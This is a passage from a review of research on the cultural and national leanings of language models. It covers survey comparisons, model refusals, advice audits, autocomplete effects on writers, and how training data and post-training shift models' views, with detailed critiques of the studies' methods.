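The best evidence that the lean is real comes from a different questionnaire. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. It gave the models no persona, asked each question 20 times and compared each model's most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and of people in the more Western countries. The order of the options was fixed here too, but that is unlikely to produce the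 same lean across two sets of questions and two generations of models.

### Comparing noise with countries

To judge which country a model resembles, researchers should compare the noise in its answers with the differences between countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) made this comparison for five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested three assumptions behind survey studies of models: that the answers are stable, that results on a few issues extend to others, and that a prompt can steer a model toward a chosen culture.

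To test stability, researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the sample was 0.114, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

They found similar instability in a hiring task, where models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters greatly changed its preference between letters with a long-term outlook and those with a short-term one, but barely changed its preferences about hierarchy.

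*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that the method a model uses to choose its words can greatly change its survey results. Libovický compared four small models with the World Values Survey, using the average squared difference between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering and chose its words partly at random, it was 0.022 from the United States, which would suggest an almost Western respondent. When it reasoned but always chose the likeliest next word, it was 0.188 away, further from Americans than Iranians are.

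For the second assumption, Khan and colleagues used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and attitudes to uncertainty. They grouped 65 countries using all six dimensions, then using only one or two, and the groups matched little better than chance. This held for both the real survey data and the models' imitations of each country, so the problem applies to short questionnaires in general. For example, a model's answers may match those of Swedes on religion but not on work.

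Telling models to answer as people from a given country also worked poorly. Khan and colleagues found that the models' answers were then on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Prompts optimised by a program reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap may arise because a single answer from a model often falls at the end of a scale, while a country's average rarely does.

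In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier study had made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered four options with no neutral one, GPT-4o also favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries.

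### Refusals as missing data

Across all 30 wordings, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused the question on national pride. These refusals kept both models off the map. The questions are among those that separate countries most clearly on the map, and developers are likely to treat them as sensitive when they train a model to be safe.

If researchers record a model's refusal to answer as zero variation, the model looks perfectly consistent. If they leave refusals out, the remaining answers may be unrepresentative. For example, Mistral-7B gave a usable answer to only 18 of the 30 wordings of the abortion question. Suppose those 18 answers averaged 8 out of 10, and the other 12 would have averaged 2. The researchers would report an average of 8, when the average across all 30 wordings would have been 5.6.

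Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the result. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often declined the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they restored the original, the median fell to 0.95, but AceGPT gave a usable answer in only four of the 30 wordings.

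Refusals can also determine what researchers study. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single World Values Survey question, chosen partly because two alternatives seemed more likely to trigger refusals. The chosen question drew no refusals in 31,500 attempts. Choosing questions this way produces complete data, but it also steers research away from the subjects that models are most likely to refuse to discuss.

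Nguyen and Ahmad expect refusals to become more common as safety training spreads, but Wightman and colleagues found mixed results in newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time, up from 8.5% for Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.6%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.2. To compare all ten models on the same set, Wightman and colleagues had to drop eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. Four of those eight were also among the questions that people most often left unanswered.

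### What the Chinese and Arabic models show

Tao and colleagues suggested that the mix of training text might explain the Western lean. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that, if so, models trained on a lot of Chinese or Arabic text should move towards Chinese or Arab values. However, they point out that the three Qwen models are all on the self-expression side and that AceGPT cannot be placed. When they filled in its missing answer on national pride with the middle of the scale, as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

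These results count against a simple version of the explanation, in which a model takes on the values of the country where it was built. But Nguyen and Ahmad did not measure what share of Qwen's training text was Chinese, or what values that text contained, and a Chinese company can train a model on a lot of English text. The three Qwen models probably learned from similar text but are far apart on the vertical axis, so something besides the text must affect their positions.

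Random noise does not always explain a model's unusual survey answers. Qwen2.5-3B's answers were among the most consistent in the study, but they did not resemble those of any real population. They placed the model so far up the map that it did not fit on Nguyen and Ahmad's chart.

AceGPT is an even weaker test. According to *ALLaM* (2024), AceGPT's developers built it from Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) reports that they added a large body of Arabic text, example answers in Arabic written by GPT-4, and a reward system meant to reflect Arab culture. If AceGPT's answers did lean Western, the cause could be Llama 2's original training, GPT-4's example answers, or Arabic training that failed to change the model's values. Comparing AceGPT with Llama 2 on the same questions would help separate these causes, but Llama 2 was not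 among the twelve models.

Nguyen and Ahmad also asked all their questions in English, even when testing the Chinese and Arabic models. Eight of their nine open models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which makes them far smaller than the largest commercial models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) helps with both limits. The team wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or freedom-minded. They gave these to 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also gave 11 of the models a Russian translation.

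Switching to Russian changed the share of secular or freedom-minded choices by only about three percentage points on average. The role given to the model had a much larger effect, with models making such choices 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but 57% when acting for a user. The models' ranking still mostly held across roles, topics and languages, and changed least at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role.

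*GYROval* did not test people, so it cannot show whether these models are more Western than people are. It also kept the options in a fixed order, usually with the secular or freedom-minded one second, so a bias towards the second option could inflate the overall percentages. Such a bias would not explain why language had little effect, since the order was the same in Russian. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also reports that models' value profiles hardly changed with the language of the questionnaire, with correlations of at least 0.95. However, an earlier study by Didenko's team, which used different questions, found large language effects. Neither newer result shows how AceGPT would answer in Arabic.

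### What a survey study of a model should report

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether a result would survive a reasonable change in method. That means at least the following:

- **The exact set-up.** The study should give the model version, the dates, the full prompts and the settings that control randomness. Companies can update a model without announcing it, so "we asked ChatGPT" is not enough.
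- **Results across wordings and option orders.** Repeating one prompt is not a substitute. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), the repeat-run reliability of simulated survey answers was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 1 is perfect agreement, and between 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. But a model can repeat itself perfectly and still change its answer when the options swap places.
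- **Separate figures for each source of variation.** *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains a standard statistical method for this, called generalizability theory. It distinguishes changes that reorder the things being compared from changes that raise or lower every score. A study that ranks models can tolerate the second kind, but one that places a model next to Finland cannot.
- **A human yardstick and a margin of error.** A map position should come with a region showing how far it moves across prompts, alongside the distances between real countries.
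- **Every refusal, question by question.** Comparisons between models should include a version limited to the questions that all of them answered.
- **The results for every question, including unstable ones.** Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 when attributing a culture to a model. In their data this would remove a median of four questions out of ten per model, and not the same four each time. It could also remove questions on which the models nearly agree, which may be where a shared lean is clearest.
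- **A plan published in advance.** Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their prompts and analysis before they collect any answers, as many psychologists now do. With 30 wordings to choose from, a researcher could otherwise pick the one that puts the model nearest to the country they expected.

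## What models say when people ask for advice, facts or help with writing

A model can behave differently when people ask it for help than when it answers a survey. People describe an unhappy marriage and ask what to do, ask for a recipe, or let the model finish an email, but few ask it to rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10. A survey question has fixed options and no information about who is asking, whereas a request for advice usually includes the person's circumstances and often what they would like to do. The model's role also matters, since in Didenko's scenarios models made far fewer secular or freedom-minded choices when acting for a user than when judging someone else.

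*Break the Checkbox* (2025) compared prompt formats using World Values Survey material in English and local languages. The models' answers changed with how tightly the format constrained them, and free-form answers were often closer to the views of the culture being studied. Multiple-choice surveys may therefore exaggerate how much a model's answers differ from its users' views.

### Advice on marriage, work and family

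In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of them, the user wants one thing while family, community or someone in authority expects another. One user is failing a degree that their parents went into debt to pay for. Others feel nothing for the person their family wants them to marry, want to see a therapist against their family's wishes, or think their manager is making a costly mistake. Every prompt ends with "What should I do?"

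The imagined users came from ten countries. For nine of these, each model received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English with no country named. This produced 840 responses, 810 for the nine countries and 30 for the United States.

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averaged their scores. To represent local values, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one World Values Survey question and converted each country's average answer to a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is the advice score minus this converted answer, which the paper calls the anchor.

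The models' advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest on whether a wife should keep her career (1.85) and on arranged marriage (1.78). On challenging a manager, the advice was 0.26 points less individualist than the anchors, because the models tended to recommend caution.

The table shows the results by country, calculated from the scores and anchors in the paper's appendices.

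| User's country | Average advice score | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

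The paper describes Nigeria and India as having the largest gaps, but its figures show larger gaps for Russia and China than for India. The advice was also more individualist than the anchor for Americans, so average American values alone would not explain it.

A third of the prompts behind Nigeria's figure were identical to the American ones and didn't indicate where the user lived, because the audit treated English as Nigeria's local language. Answers to those prompts averaged 4.17, compared with about 3.8 when the user mentioned being from Nigeria.

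### How one dilemma gets its score

In one dilemma, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job and run the household, but she does not want to. In the paper's worked example, she adds that she is from India, and the judges' scores for the model's reply average 3.9. Subtracting an anchor of 2.08 gives a gap of 1.82. But the paper's appendix lists India's anchor for this question as 1.00, which would make the gap 2.90. The 2.08 figure is India's average across all five survey questions in the audit. The published country results match the appendix, so the figure in the worked example is probably just a slip.

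The choice of survey questions is a more serious problem. The audit labels them authority (Q71), gender roles (Q75), divorce (Q45), obedience (Q31) and religion (Q6). Only the religion label is right, according to the IHSN survey catalogue's list of seventh-wave questions. Q71 asks about confidence in the government, Q75 about confidence in universities, Q45 about whether greater respect for authority would be good, and Q31 about whether men make better business executives. The question on divorce is Q185, and the one on children's obedience is Q17.

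The anchors suggest that more than the printed numbers is wrong. The supposed divorce anchors are 5.00 for Japan, 2.39 for India, 2.35 for Germany and 2.10 for the United States, and it is hard to believe that Germans and Americans accept divorce less than Indians do. The Japanese and American values make much more sense as answers about authority. In the catalogue's data, 80.6% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, while 55.4% of Americans called it a good thing. The audit therefore seems to have compared advice about leaving a marriage with opinions about authority, and advice about a wife's career with trust in universities.

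The scaling is doubtful too. According to the paper, an anchor of 5.00 means that a country's average is at the end of the question's scale. That would require every respondent to give the same extreme answer, and Japanese respondents did not. More likely, the calculation stretched the anchors between the lowest and highest countries. An anchor of 5 would then mean "high compared with other countries", while a judge's 5 means strongly individualist advice, so subtracting one from the other would not measure how far the advice is from local values.

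### What the audit still shows

The judges' scores don't depend on the anchors. In English with no country named, the advice averaged 4.23, well above the balanced score of 3. With the country named in English, it averaged 3.05 for India, 3.50 for China, Japan and Mexico, and 4.40 for Germany. The models favoured the individual by default, but one sentence about where the user was from could change their advice a lot.

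Workplace authority is also an exception here, though a milder one. The models gave strongly individualist advice about marriage but fairly balanced advice about challenging a manager. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives average advice scores of about 4.3 on the wife's career, 4.2 on the arranged marriage and 3.1 on challenging the manager.

The Japanese result is much less certain. Jeripity Venkata argues that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, and finds that the negative gap persists without the marriage and gender dilemmas. But most of the remaining dilemmas also have mislabelled anchors. The religion anchor is correctly labelled, and Japan scores 5.00 on it, but someone who considers religion unimportant may still want to attend an event that matters to their family.

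Prompt language had only small effects once the user had named a country. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not differ significantly between the two.

These findings depend on two AI judges whose scores correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation. Averaging the scores reduces random disagreement but can't remove a bias both judges share, and nobody from the ten countries checked the scores. The judges also knew which country the user was from, which could have influenced them. It is reassuring that they gave nearly the same average score to the American answers (4.23) and to the Nigerian answers to identical prompts (4.17).

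The dilemmas may produce much of the individualism in the answers. The wife has already written that she doesn't want to give up her career, and the user with anxiety has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist. An assistant that supports what its users want will look individualist on such prompts, whatever culture it learned from. A better test would include the reverse case, such as a woman who wants to stay at home while her friends press her to keep working. A model that supports what users want would back her decision, while one that puts careers first would advise her to keep working.

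### Which country comes to mind

Models also make cultural choices unprompted, such as which country to use as an example. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that named no place, such as what values shape family life or which traditional dances exist. They translated these into 23 other languages and put all 31,680 questions to eight models, telling each model to answer briefly and choose a place. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the countries in each answer, and it was 98% accurate on a sample of 264.

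The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. They did so in 43% of answers for Cohere's Command R and up to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. An earlier study by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, found that when asked about things like holidays and songs in languages other than English, GPT models often gave examples from English-speaking culture. Most answers in the newer study did not default to that culture, but the two studies used different models and questions, so they don't prove that models have improved.

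When the models chose a country elsewhere, they most often chose Japan or the United States.

| Model | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1,861 | 483 |
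| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Japan leads in five models, the United States leads in two, and the two are tied in Gemini, so the "all" in the paper's title is an exaggeration. The table also leaves out mentions of the United States in answers to English questions, because English counts as the country's own language. Excluding the English and Japanese questions, Japan and the United States each lead in 11 of the remaining 22 languages.

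Japan's prominence is most striking in English. The eight models mentioned it 2,893 times in response to 10,560 English questions, while countries where English is official, including the United States, Britain and India, together made up 31% of answers. But the United States came ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

A model may choose Japan as an example because so much has been written about Japanese customs for readers who find them distinctive, so the choice doesn't show that the model has Japanese values. The instruction also requires the model to choose a place, which an ordinary user would often do instead. Still, these results are difficult to explain if models simply treat Western life as the default. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that references were more evenly spread in base models than in post-trained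 ones.

The study also defines a local answer loosely. If someone in Mozambique asks a question in Portuguese and gets an answer about Brazil, the study counts it as a match. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and several date from 2024, so the exact preferences may differ in current assistants.

### Names and dishes in Asian languages

A model may identify the right country and still suggest the wrong food. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Native speakers sorted 19,530 names, dishes, drinks, authors, places and sports clubs into those associated with the local culture and those associated with Europe or North America. The team also took 2,173 social media posts and replaced the relevant item in each with a blank. In one Korean example, the writer is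 going to Korea and absolutely has to try [blank].

The researchers compared how likely a model considered each Western item and each local item as a way to fill the blank. If there are *N* local items *a*, *M* Western items *b* and a sentence *c*, the Cultural Bias Score is the share of pairs in which the Western item is likelier:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{P(b_j \mid c) > P(a_i \mid c)\}$$

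A model with no preference would score about 50%, and one that uses the context correctly should score close to zero on sentences where only a local item makes sense. On those sentences, the four models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B) mostly scored between 30% and 40%. They scored only slightly higher on neutral sentences, such as one about what the writer is definitely eating today. So the models preferred local items overall, but clues about the setting barely strengthened that preference.

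The score measures how often a model ranks a Western item above a local one, which is different from how often a user would see a mistake. Suppose a model ranks two Korean dishes, bibimbap and the less famous hotteok, alongside pizza and lasagna. If bibimbap is likeliest, followed by pizza, hotteok and lasagna, the Western dish wins one of the four pairs and the score is 25%. But if the model filled the blank with its top choice, it would write bibimbap every time. The score penalises a model for ranking pizza above obscure local dishes, and that ranking may partly reflect how often people write about pizza.

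*Camellia* extends CAMeL, a 2024 benchmark for Arabic that Naous also led. According to *Entangled in Representations* (2025), CAMeL compares how models behave in Arab and Western settings when they write stories, pick out names in text and judge sentiment. Naous and colleagues report that models in the Arabic study often favoured Western items and performed better on them.

The Asian results are more mixed. When the researchers swapped local and Western items in the same sentence and asked models whether its tone was positive or negative, Llama and Gemma tended to link the Western items with negative sentiment, while Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment. In many of the languages, models were also better at finding a local name in a paragraph than a Western one, though Llama and Qwen did worse on local names in Vietnamese and Urdu. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba,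 filled the blanks best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This could be because it was trained on more text from the region, but Alibaba has not released its training data.

### Writing with autocomplete

The studies described so far measure only what models produce. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether such output changes what people write. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country, and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, up to ten words at a time, and writers could press tab to accept one or keep typing.

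Each person wrote at least 50 words in English for each of four tasks: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The model's most common suggestions for the food and holiday tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas. The researchers describe this as a Western bias, although sushi fits better with the tendency towards Japanese examples that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found.

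| Average per task | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of final text from the AI | 53% | 42% |
| Tasks with at least one suggestion modified | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Time without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Indians relied more on the model's suggestions than Americans did, and both groups finished faster with them. The paper concludes that Americans benefited more, but only by dividing writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians saved more total time per task, about 99 seconds compared with 71 for Americans, though the difference was not statistically significant. The claim that Indians had to correct the model more often is also weak, because the significance test treated 100 random resamples of the same tasks as separate data, which makes a four-point difference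 look far more certain than it is.

The main finding was that the suggestions made essays within each country more alike and Indian essays more like American ones. The researchers measured this by converting each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar the lists were for essays on the same subject. They also read the essays for cultural references and report that Indians who used the suggestions moved towards Western preferences and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would.

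This is better evidence of an effect on users than any comparison of models with surveys, because the researchers assigned people to the two conditions at random. But the study was small, with 24 Indians writing without AI, and it measured what people wrote rather than what they believed. Someone might accept "pizza" to finish a paid task sooner without changing their favourite food. In a pilot, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained something Indian, so a writer who typed "biryani" first would probably have seen more suitable ones.

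Every writer who had AI help used GPT-4o, so the experiment can't fully separate a pull towards American culture from a pull towards that model's usual phrasing. To separate the two, researchers need to vary the cultural style of the assistance.

### When the draft clashes with the writer

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write emails in their own language to an imagined boss. Each wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite hedges. In the emails, they asked for a favour, disagreed with the boss or refused a task. The researchers, who had registered their hypotheses in advance, counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

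Unaided, the Japanese employees used more of these markers than the Americans. The direct draft reduced the Japanese writers' count by 3.70 markers per 100 words, while the indirect draft changed it by 0.23. For the Americans, the indirect draft added 4.90 markers per 100 words, while the direct draft changed the count by 0.53. So an assistant's style can make either group write more like the other.

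Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. Such drafts do produce larger changes, but this may be mostly because they start further from the writer's usual style. On average, at least 87% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Suppose a Japanese writer who normally uses seven markers per 100 words submits a draft unchanged. A draft with three markers per 100 words produces a change of four, while a draft with seven produces no change, even though the writer accepted both in full.

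Their statistical model supports this reading. Among people from the same country with the same kind of draft, each extra marker in a person's unaided email lowered the predicted change between that email and the one they wrote with AI by 0.93, so only 0.07 of the extra marker remained. Part of this is because a single short email is a noisy measure of someone's style, but the writers' own habits had clearly almost vanished from the emails they sent.

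The experiment probably overstates what happens at work. Sakai and colleagues chose the pairs of drafts that differed most in style, and analysed only people who had requested a draft both times, as 97% of the eligible Japanese and 64% of the eligible Americans had. Some who declined a draft wanted the email to reflect how they really felt. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japanese, all three wrote more indirect drafts than they did in English. A Japanese employee using one of these models in Japanese may therefore get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment.

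*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. This is closer to the worry about AI spreading individualism than changes in people's emails are, since those need not affect what the writer cares about. Still, a temporary shift is much weaker than a lasting change in values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on a writing assistant when the researchers presented it as having values, so thinking about the values behind a tool may change how people respond to it. Most autocomplete tools come with no such description, which gives users little reason to wonder whose habits the suggestions reflect.

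## Whose text and ratings go in, and which training stage sets the values

Experiments on training indicate that post-training plays a bigger role in making models WEIRD than critics assume. Critics usually blame the dominance of English on the web, which page counts confirm.

### Where the web text comes from

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, report that 42.1% of its pages are in English, which 18.5% of the world's people speak. English makes up 57.4% of the data volume on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts whole sites instead of pages, and puts English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026, up from 49.2% a year earlier. Spanish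 is next at 6.0%.

Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's figures for early 2026, European domains account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. But another 45% of pages have .com or .net addresses, which anyone can register. These presumably include most American pages, since North American domains account for only 1.6%. Russia's national domain is the largest, just ahead of Germany's. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl is working to improve its coverage of languages that large web datasets often overlook.

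Developers filter and reweight this raw material before training, and they often keep the result secret. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied four chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, two base models whose makers had not released their pretraining data.

Even a complete count of the languages in the training data would not show whose outlook the text reflects. Newspapers in Lagos publish in English, and so do many Indian bloggers. A Swahili page may be a translation of an American company's help pages, and a tourist may have written an English page about Japanese weddings.

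*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply 5.3% of the Arabic text and 3.4% of the Turkish text in *FineWeb-2*, a large multilingual web dataset for training models. In several smaller languages, the outlets of one or a few states supply between 5% and 18%. A developer who adds text in one of these languages to make a model more local also adds a good deal of text that a government wants people to read.

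AI wrote some of the text that models are trained on. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026, correcting for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and since early 2025 it had grown by about eight percentage points a year. Developers also generate training text on purpose. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Phi-4, whose pretraining data was about 40% synthetic. A new model may therefore pick up part of its outlook from older models.

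### Who writes and rates the answers

Post-training uses far less text, and it is harder to find out who produced it. One visible source is people's conversations with chatbots. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) samples 600 of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. English accounts for 76.3% of the sample, while English speakers make up 25.9% of internet users, according to an estimate the paper credits to the International Telecommunication Union. Chinese accounts for 1.8% of the sample and 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appear once. Many Chinese users have domestic chatbots, which probably explains part of their low share, but that explanation works less well for Hindi.

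The example answers that developers use can be even more lopsided. Ryan and colleagues ran language detection on two sets of them and found that UltraChat was 99.9% English, while the set used to train a model called Tülu was 86.9% English, although its makers had meant it to be entirely English. The 13% in other languages seems to have helped, because the Tülu model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, including English.

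OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. According to Ryan and colleagues, most later datasets of human preferences came without such information about the raters. Often the rater is now a model rather than a person. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied were trained on preference ratings by GPT-4.

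Knowing where human raters live would not tell us whose preferences they record. Kenya is a hub for this kind of work, and Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers there, some of them employed directly by large technology companies. A worker in Nairobi who applies an American company's guidelines may be recording the company's preferences rather than her own.

### Opinions before and after post-training

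The most direct way to separate the two stages is to test a model before and after post-training. Ryan and colleagues did this in 2024 with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polls that Durmus and colleagues introduced. They kept the 245 questions that people in all seven countries they chose had answered, and measured how closely each model's distribution of responses matched each country's. The table shows how many percentage points higher the match was with the United States than with three other countries.

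| Compared with | Llama 2, base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models were also all closer to Nigerian than to US opinion before post-training, and closer to US opinion afterwards. Their closeness to the United States relative to Germany or Australia did not change significantly. So post-training moved these models towards Western opinion in general, though only by a few points. The initial similarity to Nigeria may mean little, since a base model that can barely do the task can resemble a country by chance.

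Another test in the same paper points the other way. One of the chat models, Starling, learned from a reward model, a separate program that scores answers during training. Ryan and colleagues had this reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched how Americans rate them in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. But Starling did not adopt that ranking. Its preferences between countries, and those of the other chat models, stayed close to those of the base models they came from. Ryan and colleagues conclude that preferences from pretraining survive on subjects that never come up in preference training.

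### Seven models judge disputes between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained versions of seven models from seven companies, four of them Chinese, two American and one French. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries and filled them in with 28 pairs of real countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. One government calls the incursion a navigation error, and the other calls it deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably.

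To cancel any effect of answer order, Bladon and Bent swapped the countries around. They also asked which one acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should pick China for one question and its opponent for the other. They kept the 31 scenarios where answers usually flipped in this way. Their score is the log-odds of siding with China, calculated from the probabilities *P* that the model gives to the two answers:

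$$\text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

Zero means that both answers are equally likely. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so +1 means 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, +3 means about 20 to 1, and −1 means 2.7 to 1 against. These are the results for the Chinese models in English:

| Model | Developer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
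| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen changed by far the most. In a typical dispute, its base version would side with China about 46% of the time, and its post-trained version about 95% of the time. The three Western models all moved against China, ending at −0.96 (Llama 3), −1.01 (Gemma 4) and −2.77 (Mistral). Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the expected direction, which is towards China for a Chinese company's model and away from it for a Western company's.

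The lean also appears with invented names, so it does not depend only on facts the model learned about real countries. When Bladon and Bent used such names, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most.

### How far the country results go

With only seven shifts, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight if the direction of each were a coin toss. The shifts are statistically significant at the usual threshold when a test also accounts for their size. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

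Loyalty to the home country does not describe the pattern well either. The Western models' responses were least hostile to China when its opponent was the United States, the opposite of what American patriotism would produce. Mistral's responses went against France in English (−1.46) and favored it only in French (+0.45).

Qwen's lean toward China also shrank when Bladon and Bent had each model write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Its log-odds fell to +0.84, and over 60 answers it picked China about as often as the other country. A user who asked for a reasoned opinion would therefore see much weaker favouritism than odds of 18 to 1.

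The claim that the base models are neutral is the weakest part of the argument. Six of the seven scored between −0.73 and −0.15, and −0.73 already means odds of two to one against China. The seventh, GLM, scored −1.47, and Bladon and Bent set it aside because they suspect its "base" version has had some post-training. Mistral's base version gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence.

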